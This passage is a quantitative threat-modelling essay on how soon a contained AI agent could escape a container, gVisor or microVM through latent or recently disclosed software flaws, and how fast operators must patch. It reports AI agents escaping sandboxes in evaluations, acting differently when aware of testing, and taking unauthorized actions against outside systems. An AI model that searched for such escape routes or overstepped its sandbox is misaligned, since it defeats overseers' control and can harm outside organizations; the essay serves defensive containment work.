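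If the same rule applied to AI agents, an operator could protect a sandbox well by searching it thoroughly with the agent's own model, because the agent would need a vastly larger budget to find much that the operator had missed. AISI's simulated network attack gives some evidence of such diminishing returns, since a larger budget helped far less than a newer model did. But that test did not measure the discovery of latent flaws, and OpenAI's Linux search gives the yield at only one budget. A direct test would run the same agents on the same code with several budgets.

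The rule probably holds only roughly. An agent that repeatedly searches the same code will tend to find the same easy flaws, much as a fuzzer does. Unlike a random fuzzer, though, it can reason about the code and use one flaw to find others like it, as happened with radare2. Finding a cluster of related flaws might therefore take little more effort than finding the first.

More importantly, the rule applies to one fuzzer at a time. A different method can make hard-to-find flaws easy to find, so the defenders' earlier spending protects them much less. In Linux, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948. If each doubling of the older model's budget had added 100 flaws, which is only a guess, that model would have needed more than 200 times its budget to match the newer one. A defender is therefore likely to gain more by repeating the search with each new model than by searching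 for longer with an old one.

Flaws are most likely to run out in small components that rarely change. If a microVM's monitor gained one findable flaw a year and maintainers removed flaws at the same 10% a month, it would eventually average less than one findable flaw, compared with 200 for a kernel that gained 20 a month. A stronger model could still reveal old flaws in the monitor, but repeating the search would be cheap. Covering Firecracker's 50,000 lines would cost about $22,000 at the cost per line of OpenAI's Linux search. Since most escapes from a microVM need a flaw in the monitor, removing the monitor's flaws could block those escapes even while the host's kernel still had hundreds of flaws.

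## How soon a contained agent could find a way out

The same agent might leave a container within days and never get out of a microVM whose monitor has no flaw it can find. For an agent to escape by finding a flaw, five things have to be true:

- The sandbox has at least one escape flaw that the agent is able to find.
- The agent finds flaws at something like the published rates.
- It can turn one of its finds into an escape.
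- Defenders have not already fixed that flaw.
- The agent looks for a way out in the first place.

There are reasons to doubt each of these, but some of the doubts change the estimate far more than others.

### The share of finds that would be enough

OpenAI's Linux search produced about 95 distinct flaws a day that the agent had shown to be exploitable. If a fraction *f* of such flaws would each be enough to let an agent leave its sandbox, an agent working at that rate would take an average of 1/(95*f*) days to find one. The wait varies a lot, and there is about a 10% chance that it will be a tenth of the average or less.

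| *f* | 10% chance within | Even odds within | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 hours | 18 hours | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 1 day | 7 days | 10.5 days |
| 0.01% | 11 days | 73 days | 105 days |

The value of *f* is unknown and varies between sandboxes. The closest public evidence is that 21 of OpenAI's exploits for administrator rights also worked in a hardened test environment, which exposes much less of the kernel. If they used 21 different flaws, about 2.2% of the 948 finds would have worked there, and the search would have produced one such flaw about every 11 hours.

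A tightly configured container might expose even less of the kernel than that environment, which would lower *f*. But most of OpenAI's testing used typical Linux systems, and agents that targeted the hardened environment from the start might have done better. For a container that shares the host's kernel, 1% is a reasonable first guess, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

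This estimate is a poor guess for designs such as gVisor and microVMs. gVisor passes few of the agent's requests to the host's kernel, so the agent would be unable to reach most Linux flaws. In a microVM, a flaw in the host's kernel is generally not enough to let the agent escape unless the virtual machine monitor has a flaw too.

### Whether there is anything to find

The waits in the table apply to an agent that never runs out of flaws to find. The 105-day wait requires finding about 10,000 flaws, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's agents found. If the agent could find only 948 flaws, and each had a 0.01% chance of being an escape flaw, the chance that none was an escape flaw would be 91%. It would fall to 39% if each flaw's chance were 0.1%, and to less than one in 10,000 if it were 1%.

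So when *f* is very low, an expected wait is misleading, because the sandbox may have no escape flaw that the agent can find. In that case, searching for longer won't help until the code changes or a stronger model replaces the agent.

This matters most for microVMs. At OpenAI's cost per line, an agent could search a 50,000-line monitor for about $22,000, roughly what OpenAI's agents spent every four hours. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor contains an escape flaw within the agent's ability. The chance of escape would approach 10% soon after the search began and stay there even if the agent kept looking.

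Containment depends on more than a small monitor. In four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems after a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. Estimates based on software flaws leave out such mistakes, so the chance of a containment failure is higher than the chance of an escape through a latent flaw.

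### What a realistic budget buys

OpenAI's agents used about $121,000 of computing a day to find their 95 flaws a day. Few contained agents have a budget close to that. At the same cost per flaw, an agent with $1,000 a day would find an average of 0.78 flaws a day. If *f* is 1%, its expected wait would be about 128 days instead of one.

Even $1,000 pays for a lot of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so $1,000 would pay for 25 million output tokens.

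Scaling the budget down in proportion probably overstates what very small budgets can do. OpenAI's agents spent an average of about $240 on each section of code they examined. An agent with $5 for a routine task would run out of money long before it examined one section as thoroughly.

A contained agent may also lack the source code and private test machines that OpenAI's agents had. If this cut its yield to a tenth, the expected wait would be ten times as long. For an agent with $1,000 a day and an *f* of 1%, the wait would be three and a half years.

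Better models, however, lower the estimate. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the July run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $513,690 and exploited 166 flaws, or about $3,090 each. By October the cost per flaw had fallen to about $1,280, even though Linux had received three more months of fixes. The later run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws but cost more than twice as much, so it exploited about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar.

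The length of OpenAI's run is also uncertain. If it took 30 hours, as Amprazis says, rather than ten days, the daily rate was eight times higher, and the expected wait at an *f* of 0.1% falls from 10.5 days to 1.3. The cost per find stays the same.

### From a find to an escape

After finding a suitable flaw, the agent has to build a working escape. OpenAI's agents had a working exploit for every flaw they found, but few of these exploits worked in the hardened environment. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted, Radar Digital reports. Experts who judge which flaws are usable may therefore set *f* too low.

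The UK AI Security Institute's container benchmark tests this step more directly. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturated the 18 public tasks, meaning they were too easy to measure its ability. Each task contains a weakness of a known kind, and the agent knows it is supposed to escape. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent recognizes and uses a weakness, but not how quickly it finds an undiscovered flaw.

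The benchmark also has no monitoring that could interrupt the agent, and it excludes escapes from virtual machines. It does support the premise that a strong model can turn a usable flaw into an escape from a container. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, compared with OpenAI's $1,280 per find. Although the tasks were very different, this suggests that finding a flaw costs more than using it to escape.

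### What defenders have already found

About 42% of OpenAI's finds had been fixed, were being fixed or were under public discussion by the end of the study. If only the other 58% are counted, the expected wait at an *f* of 0.1% rises from 10.5 days to about 18.

This estimate is too favorable to defenders, because an agent can still use a flaw that has been publicly discussed. Developers had fixed only 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of Linux. Excluding only those 61 gives a wait of about 11 days. Escape flaws might be fixed more often than average, since OpenAI sent its most serious findings to the maintainers first.

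Defenders gain much time only if they fix nearly all the flaws the agent would find. Fixing half of them doubles the wait from 10.5 days to 21, fixing 90% extends it to 105 days, and fixing 99% extends it to almost three years. An operator who searches the sandbox for flaws with the agent's own model might fix that high a share of the flaws that model would find, but defenders who relied on other people's discoveries in Linux would have fixed a far smaller share.

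### Whether the agent looks for a way out

An agent may look for a way out of its sandbox because that is the easiest way to finish its task, even though leaving is not part of most agents' tasks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to find a subtle flaw in well-tested code. On an average Linux system, getting past the container may be easier than finding the flaw. The paper concludes that a test environment has to be more secure than the software under test.

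*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation Anthropic built to measure how often models give in to this kind of temptation. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the model never receives permission to leave. The evaluation combines 26 weakened sandboxes with various tasks and pressures, such as deadlines, to produce more than 1,700 scenarios.

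In a separate Anthropic evaluation of sandbox escape, Claude Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newer model was also better at finding flaws. A model can therefore become less likely to escape even as it becomes more capable of escaping.

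The 3.1% is not the share of scenarios in which containment would have failed, because an agent can reach outside the sandbox without using what it finds there. In Siren, the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%.

All of these rates come from sandboxes with a deliberate weakness. An agent that exploits an easy weakness might not spend hundreds of dollars looking for a hidden flaw in a well-built sandbox. The rates therefore probably overestimate how often an agent would search seriously for a way out during ordinary tasks.

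They could also be too low, because models may behave better when they suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The audits were separate from the sandbox tests, but the same doubt applies to both.

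Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better, though training on boundaries may have helped (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). So an operator can't assume that the next model will be as restrained as Mythos 5.2.

An agent's instructions affect its willingness to reach outside its sandbox about as much as the choice of model does. Faisal reports that models were 68% to 96% less likely to do this when their instructions named the type of sandbox and listed explicit rules, including one to stop and report when the task needed something they had not been given. Removing deadlines and warnings about costs changed the rate by at most six percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

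Anthropic also tested a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With these two measures and the explicit rules, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. The measures take little effort to add, but they make an escape less likely only by changing what the agent attempts. 杨 notes Anthropic's warning that they do not replace correct configuration and patching.

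Agents doing security work differ because searching for flaws is their task. In a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access deliberately enabled, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An operator who assigns this work should assume the agent will search for flaws and consider only whether it will keep to the intended target.

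### One run and a thousand runs

Suppose an agent spends $1,000 on computing to search for a way out, and *f* is 1%. At $1,280 per find, it can expect 0.78 finds, so its chance of finding at least one escape flaw is about 0.8%.

Each such run has a 99.2% chance of turning up no escape flaws, but a thousand of them would turn up 7.8 on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape flaw is 1 − e<sup>−7.8</sup>, or more than 99.9%.

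An operator could easily miss an escape flaw in testing. A trial of 100 runs would have a 46% chance of finding none, and the operator might then approve the sandbox for a thousand runs.

In this simple calculation, the overall risk depends only on total spending on search, so a thousand runs at $1,000 each carry the same risk as one run at $1 million.

| Total spent on searching | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
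|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| $100,000 | 54% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| $1 million | More than 99.9% | 54% | 7.5% |

In practice the runs would not be independent, since they all face the same sandbox. Suppose an operator thinks a sandbox is equally likely to have an *f* of 2% or no escape flaw. The average chance that one $1,000 run finds a way out is still about 0.8%. But the chance that at least one of a thousand runs does is only about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the sandbox has no flaw to find.

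Runs of the same model will also tend to find the same flaws. If a thousand runs are equivalent to only a hundred independent ones, the chance of finding at least one escape flaw is 54% instead of more than 99.9%. An operator who varies the models, tools and tasks loses some of this accidental protection, because the runs' searches then overlap less.

The rate of incidents like Anthropic's four depends heavily on which runs are counted. After identifying all four, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, a rate of one per 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an incident. Anthropic had found the first three in an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. This second rate is about 2,600 times higher and is the better guide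 for an operator whose sandbox has a similar mistake.

### A check against a real search

The security company Trail of Bits has published a test that did involve finding flaws. Its *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that one agent escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* gives the total time as roughly 12 hours. The agent failed to escape a minimal virtual machine, according to a passage from the company's post that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier's article.

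Three escapes in 12 hours is faster than the estimate would predict for one agent on a modest budget. At OpenAI's rate, finding one flaw costs more than $1,000 on average. Even if every flaw allowed an escape, three escapes would cost about $3,800 on average.

Part of the explanation is that some of the escapes used publicly known flaws, which the agent didn't have to discover. An agent attacking one boundary can also stop searching as soon as it succeeds. OpenAI's $1,280 per find includes the cost of examining thousands of sections of code and writing proposed fixes, neither of which an escaping agent needs to do. For an ordinary virtual machine, the estimate therefore probably overstates how long containment would hold.

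The failure against the minimal machine fits the earlier argument that small, simple boundaries may contain no flaw the agent can find. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one test of one model, and according to the quoted passage, more time might have been enough.

### Which input matters most

For an agent that is already searching, the expected wait depends mainly on *f* and the agent's budget, which the operator knows. This table counts only flaws that other people had not already found.

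| Searcher | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with OpenAI's budget ($121,000 a day) | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| One agent with $1,000 a day | 7 months | 6 years | 61 years |

The longest waits assume that the agent keeps finding new flaws for decades and that no stronger model replaces it. Neither is realistic.

Across many ordinary runs, the chance of an escape also depends on how often agents are willing to look for a way out. The next table gives the chance of at least one escape in a thousand runs if agents in some share of them each spend $1,000 on searching. It again counts only flaws that others had not found, and it treats the runs as independent.

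| Share of runs that search | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (the Mythos 5.2 rate) | 13% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 39% (the Mythos 5 rate) | 83% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 100% (agents told to search) | 99% | 36% | 4.4% |

The chance runs from about one in 700 to near certainty. The published figures for the other inputs vary much less than *f* does:

| Input | Range | Largest effect on the expected wait |
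|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0.01% to 1% | 100-fold |
| Share of runs that search | 3.1% to 39% | 13-fold |
| Length of OpenAI's run | 30 hours to 10 days | 8-fold |
| Cost per find | $1,280 to $3,090 | 2.4-fold |
| Share of finds not already fixed or known | 58% to 94% | 1.6-fold |

On these ranges *f* matters most, and for a microVM it could be close to zero. Willingness could matter as much for agents on ordinary tasks, because the 3.1% and 39% come from sandboxes with an easy opening. If agents searched seriously in only one ordinary run in 100,000, a thousand runs would carry almost no risk from latent flaws, whatever *f* is. But an operator can't easily verify a rate that low, and a new model or a change in instructions could raise it.

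*f* is easier to study, because an operator can estimate it for a particular sandbox from flaws that are already public. The operator could sample recent flaws that give administrator rights and count how many would have been enough to leave that sandbox before they were fixed. If 3 out of 1,000 were enough, *f* would be about 0.3%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.06% to 0.9%. That would reduce the uncertainty in *f* from a hundredfold to about fourteenfold. A sample from recent AI searches would be better where available, since AI agents may find different kinds of flaws than people do.

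## How fast patches must arrive

The public flaws an operator can use to estimate *f* can also help an agent escape. Until the sandbox's machines are running the fix for a flaw, the agent can escape without discovering one itself, which takes much less work.

Operators control part of this delay, the patch gap, and the rest depends on the people who write, package and test the fix.

### From a fix to a running machine

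A fix for the Linux kernel usually goes through four stages. First, the kernel's developers write it and add it to the main version of Linux, which engineers call upstream. A distribution such as Canonical's Ubuntu then adapts the fix to the kernel versions its users run. The distribution tests the adapted fix, and often the operator does too. Finally, the operator installs the new kernel and restarts the machine, because a running kernel normally keeps using the old code.

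Any of these stages can delay a fix. When OpenAI's Linux study ended, 299 of its 948 flaws were being discussed publicly but had no upstream fix, so no operator could have closed them by installing updates faster.

Ubuntu's process shows how long the middle stages take. *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)* explains that the kernel team checks whether a fix works, whether it might break something else, and how it fits with Ubuntu's own changes to the kernel. At least two senior members must approve the fix before it enters Ubuntu's code. It then waits for the next cutoff date. *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Canonical spends the first week after the cutoff building the kernels and checking that they start, and the second week testing them on certified hardware.

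Until September 2026, Canonical reserved its two-week cycle for critical and high-severity flaws, while other fixes went through a regular cycle of about four weeks, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). Canonical now puts all kernel fixes on a two-week cycle and starts a new cycle every week. Its *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* attributes the change to the growth in AI-driven CVEs. The main gain is therefore for flaws with lower severity ratings, which still helps containment because those ratings can be too low.

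A fix that just misses a cutoff waits a week for the next one. A tested kernel therefore comes out two to three weeks after the fix enters Ubuntu's code, and the operator's own tests and restart add to that.

Canonical offers two shortcuts. Operators can get a kernel within about a week if they skip Canonical's second week of testing, but they must then deal with any new faults in it themselves. Canonical also aims to publish a temporary workaround within 24 to 48 hours after a flaw becomes public, if a safe one exists. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this "buys the time needed to fix the vulnerability properly". When a serious kernel flaw became public in spring 2026, Ubuntu issued an update that switched off the affected part of the kernel, and it started the next security cycle early.

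Operators often put off the restart because it interrupts everything on the machine. For a sandbox host, that may mean stopping hundreds of agents. Canonical sells a service, Livepatch, that repairs a running kernel so that operators can defer the restart.

### What a public fix reveals

Open-source developers work in public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as it enters the project's code. The fix shows which lines were wrong and usually what check was missing. Someone who starts from the fix has a few lines to study, while the whole Linux kernel has around 40 million, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026).

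Working out an exploit from a patch used to take an expert. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at Google and its security company Mandiant found attackers using an AI system that exploited already patched flaws without human input. Madhavapeddy's agents had needed only a rough idea of a bug.

The danger can therefore begin well before the official announcement. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined four gVisor flaws whose CVEs came out more than five months after a fix was available. Operators who waited for the CVEs ran the flawed code throughout that time, while anyone could compare the old and new versions to look for the flaws. Operators who installed every release had the fixes months earlier.

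Developers sometimes describe a security fix without mentioning security, hoping attackers will overlook it. This worked better when few people had time to read every change. An agent can read them all, while many operators still rely on the description to decide what to install, so the omission may now hide the fix from operators more effectively than from attackers.

### Fixes that older releases never get

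Many operators run an older release that its developers still support, because it changes less than the newest code. Someone then has to backport each important fix, which means copying it from the newest code into the older release. That person is likely to skip a fix if nothing marks it as important for security.

This probably happens often, since some Linux fixes that should get a CVE number never do, and ordinary code changes can remove a security flaw without anyone recognizing it as one. A team that selects fixes by CVE number will miss both kinds of fix.

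Even a fix labelled as a security fix can be missing from a release. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, the security researcher Roi Nisimi described searching popular open-source projects for fixes that were in the newest code but not in the latest release. In most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw, and the change often cited a security advisory.

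According to Nisimi, backporting is largely manual work because only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small projects tend to concentrate on new features. Some have a label that should start an automatic backport, but nobody uses it or it doesn't work properly. An automated scan has returned thousands of results, though Nisimi did not say how many an attacker could use.

For such a flaw, the patch gap lasts until somebody notices the omission. Until then, an operator who installs every update on the day it appears still has the flaw, and anyone reading the project's public history could find it.

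### The arithmetic of the gap

Suppose two flaws become public each month, either of which would let an agent escape a particular sandbox. The average number of these flaws open at any time is the rate at which they become public multiplied by the average time each then stays unpatched. If that time is 30 days, an average of two are open.

If the flaws become public independently and at random times, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 1 − e<sup>−*rg*</sup>, where *r* is the number of relevant flaws per day and *g* is the gap in days.

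| Patch gap | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open | Days a year with at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.0 | 86% | 316 |
| 14 days | 0.93 | 61% | 221 |
| 7 days | 0.47 | 37% | 136 |
| 3 days | 0.20 | 18% | 66 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 6% | 24 |

Shortening the gap helps only a little at first. Cutting it from 30 days to about 14 still leaves the sandbox open more than half the time, because two flaws are often open at once and closing one leaves the other open.

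These chances apply to an agent that runs briefly, at a random time. An agent that stays in the sandbox all year will be there for all 24 flaws, and faster patching only gives it less time to use each one. If the agent needs two days to turn a public flaw into a working escape, a three-day gap leaves it one day to use each flaw, and a two-day gap leaves it none. But if next year's model needs only two hours, a two-day gap leaves it 46 hours.

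When gaps vary in length, the chance that at least one flaw is open depends on the average gap, so a few very late fixes can account for most of it. Suppose an operator closes 90% of flaws in three days, but the other 10% stay open for 90 days because of missed backports. The average gap is 11.7 days, and the chance is 54%, three times as high as if every fix took three days. This operator would gain far more from finding the missing fixes than from cutting the three-day fixes to two days.

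A higher rate of disclosure raises the risk just as a longer gap does. The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release has roughly quadrupled. If the number of relevant flaws had quadrupled too, an operator would have had to cut the gap from 30 days to seven and a half to keep the risk the same. The increase in relevant flaws is probably smaller, because according to TechSpot the vast majority of the documented flaws are minor or affect obsolete parts of the kernel. Kernel maintainers have also deleted some old drivers that contained dozens of flaws, which protects operators from any flaws still hidden in those drivers.

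### Flaws that only the agent knows

Even an operator who patches instantly is exposed to an escape flaw that only the agent knows about. The next table adds a chance that the agent already has such a flaw, independent of the public ones.

| Patch gap | No secret flaw | 10% chance of a secret flaw | 50% chance of a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| 7 days | 37% | 44% | 69% |
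| 3 days | 18% | 26% | 59% |
| None | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Fast patching removes most of the risk if the agent is unlikely to know of a secret software flaw. But if there is a 50% chance that it knows of one, cutting the patching delay from 30 days to three lowers the total risk only from 93% to 59%.

Fast patching helps a little once somebody else finds the agent's flaw. For a flaw that stayed secret for 6.9 years, the BUSBY average, cutting the patch gap from 30 days to three would shorten its useful life by about 1%. If defenders with AI tools instead made the flaw public after 60 days, the same cut would shorten its useful life by 30%, from 90 days to 63.

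The benefit of searching for flaws depends on how quickly operators install the fixes. When defenders find a latent flaw and publish the fix, they take the flaw away from an agent that was keeping it secret, but also reveal it to every agent that hadn't found it. An operator who installs the fix promptly is safer, but one who takes months may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

### How quickly attackers and operators act

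Attackers often exploit flaws within days of disclosure. In the third quarter of 2026, they exploited high-severity flaws after an average of three days, according to the security company Rapid7. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) is based on the same company's data. An operator who always took a week to install fixes would have been too late to prevent that 71%.

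People were behind most of these attacks. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked. The averages also cover only flaws that attackers exploited.

Sandbox operators probably can't count on having three days to patch. An outside attacker first has to find machines that have the flaw, while a contained agent is already running on one. The agent also doesn't have to wait for criminals to take an interest in the flaw.

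Most organizations take much longer than three days to patch. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) describes Verizon data on flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists because attackers are known to use them. Organizations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the listed flaws detected on their systems, and they were taking longer than before.

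The amount of work has also risen. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July 2026 monthly release. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. An operator can't realistically test hundreds of fixes one at a time, so a single faulty fix may delay the rest of the batch.

It is unclear whether the pressure will ease. Hendrix and Faler cite reports from the same week in November that Torvalds saw signs the flood of Linux fixes had peaked, and that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, predicted a much larger wave was months away. Both could be right if AI has searched Linux for flaws more than it has searched most software.

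The US government responded by shortening its deadlines. CISA (2026) issued a directive in June that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. Under the older rules, agencies had 15 days for flaws in systems exposed to the internet and roughly two weeks for flaws on CISA's list, according to Automox, which sells patching software. CISA said it made the change because AI may further shorten the time between a fix's release and the flaw's exploitation.

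According to Paubox, the deadline now depends on four criteria: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether CISA lists the flaw as exploited, whether attackers can fully automate its use, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Lower-risk flaws have deadlines of two weeks or two months. CyberScoop reports that agencies have 180 days to start meeting the deadlines, which gives them until 7 December 2026.

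An operator applying these criteria to sandboxes should change the one about internet exposure, because it is based on the assumption that the attacker is outside. A sandbox host with no internet connection is still fully exposed to the agent it contains.

Waiting for CISA to list a flaw can also be a mistake, because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an already public kernel flaw to take full control of a machine on the company's own systems. CISA listed the flaw more than five weeks later. It set a three-day deadline for that flaw and a two-week deadline for another listed the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*.

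### The case against speed

Former security officials warn in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to patch flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. A run of outages in November 2026 made this a public issue, and bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the outages were related to fixing flaws.

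The evidence of a link to patching is strong for only one of the outages. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what was known about nine outages between 12 and 17 November and found that only reports on the NSA's explicitly connected it to patching. The agency's internal network was disrupted for three days after staff patched a widely used programming language, according to Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. Several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation in *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*.

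Some of the other outages had different causes. Work on network equipment apparently led to the nationwide halt to US flights. Workday, which runs payroll for many companies, had an outage because a backup site unexpectedly wrote to live databases. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, but it is unclear from either explanation whether a security fix was involved. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything".

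Even if hurried patches caused most of the outages, the lesson for sandboxes would be limited. A bank outage stops customers from paying their bills, while a sandbox host that fails to restart stops its agents from working, which costs money but doesn't let any of them out. Operators can therefore take more risk with a patch to a sandbox than with a patch to a payment system.

A patch that weakens containment but leaves the sandbox running would be much worse than one that stops it from running. For example, an update might reset a setting that blocked network traffic, or turn a disabled part of the kernel back on. An operator short of time should therefore test the sandbox's restrictions before deploying the patch, and test performance and convenience afterward.

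Speed also puts pressure on the people who write the fixes. According to TechSpot, Linux maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day, a more than tenfold increase. Arun Sundararajan, a professor of technology and statistics, told ABC News that the ability to detect flaws had improved dramatically, but the ability to fix them had not improved as much. Tighter deadlines for operators don't help maintainers write fixes, and may make the problem worse if maintainers respond by reviewing each fix less carefully.

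Better reports can save maintainers some time. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team could reasonably work through.

### When AI writes the fix

AI agents that can find flaws this fast might also be able to write the fixes. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a test of this by the security team at 1Password, which makes a password manager. The team gave two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, six serious flaws that had become public between March and May 2026. Each flaw already had an official fix, which the team hid from the models and used for comparison.

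In some runs a model had one attempt, in others it could check its patch and try again, and in others it could explore freely. The researchers also varied the style of the instructions, some of which contained incomplete or incorrect information. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behaviour.

Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake unfixed. Some patches fixed the immediate problem but subtly changed how the program behaved. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that a highly automated patching system was more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws.

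The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose official fixes were complex and affected several parts of the code, so the models would probably do better on simpler flaws. Both companies have since released stronger models. But pancake noticed a similar weakness in the proposed fixes for radare2, which often left the same mistake in nearby code.

An incomplete fix can be worse than a late one, because it draws attention to the flaw while leaving a way to use it. In the earlier example, two relevant flaws a month and a seven-day gap gave a 37% chance that at least one flaw was open. If a quarter of the fixes are incomplete, and those flaws stay usable for another 30 days, the average gap rises to 14.5 days and the chance to 62%. Complete fixes after 14 days would give about the same chance.

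AI can also help check patches. Mierczuk and colleagues had two models grade each other's patches as well as their own, and brought in human reviewers when the models disagreed. They averaged the grades because the models differed systematically in how they judged their own work. This suggests that a model should not check its own patches.

A more demanding check is to have the agents that found the flaw try to exploit the patched software. They should look for other ways to reach the same mistake, since a patch can stop the original exploit and still miss a close variation. This would take much less work than a new search because they would start from a known flaw. The check would not catch every unwanted change in behaviour, so an engineer who knows the code would still have to review the result.

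### Replacing machines and pausing agents

An operator can also make the last stage of patching faster and safer by replacing machines rather than repairing them. The operator builds a new copy of the sandbox's software with the fix included, starts new machines from it, sends new tasks to them, and deletes the old machines as their tasks finish. If the new copy has a fault, the operator can go back to the old one, though that brings back the flaw. Deleting the old machines also removes anything an agent left on them.

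This works well for agents, because many of their tasks last minutes or hours. If the longest task takes six hours, the old machines can be gone within six hours of the first new one starting. The host has to be replaced too, because on an old host a fresh container still uses the old kernel and a fresh microVM still depends on the old monitor.

Replacement does not speed up the earlier stages. If Ubuntu takes two to three weeks to produce a tested kernel, the operator can only install an uncertified kernel or apply a workaround in the meantime. In the running example, closing every flaw with a workaround after two days would give a 12% chance that at least one was open. If only half of the flaws had a safe workaround and the rest took 17.5 days to close, the chance would be 48%.

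If a flaw has no workaround, the operator can pause the agents that could exploit it or move them to a different kind of sandbox. Doing this often is expensive, so the operator could limit it to the most capable agents or those with access to valuable systems. The machines running those agents should get the fix first.

### How short the gap has to be

The formula for the chance of an open flaw also gives the longest average gap that keeps this chance within a limit *L*, which is −ln(1 − *L*)/*r* days. This maximum depends heavily on *r*, the average number of relevant flaws that become public per day.

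| Relevant flaws made public | Longest average gap for a 5% limit | Longest average gap for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two a month | 18 hours | 3.6 hours |
| One every three months | 4.7 days | 22 hours |
| One a year | 19 days | 3.7 days |

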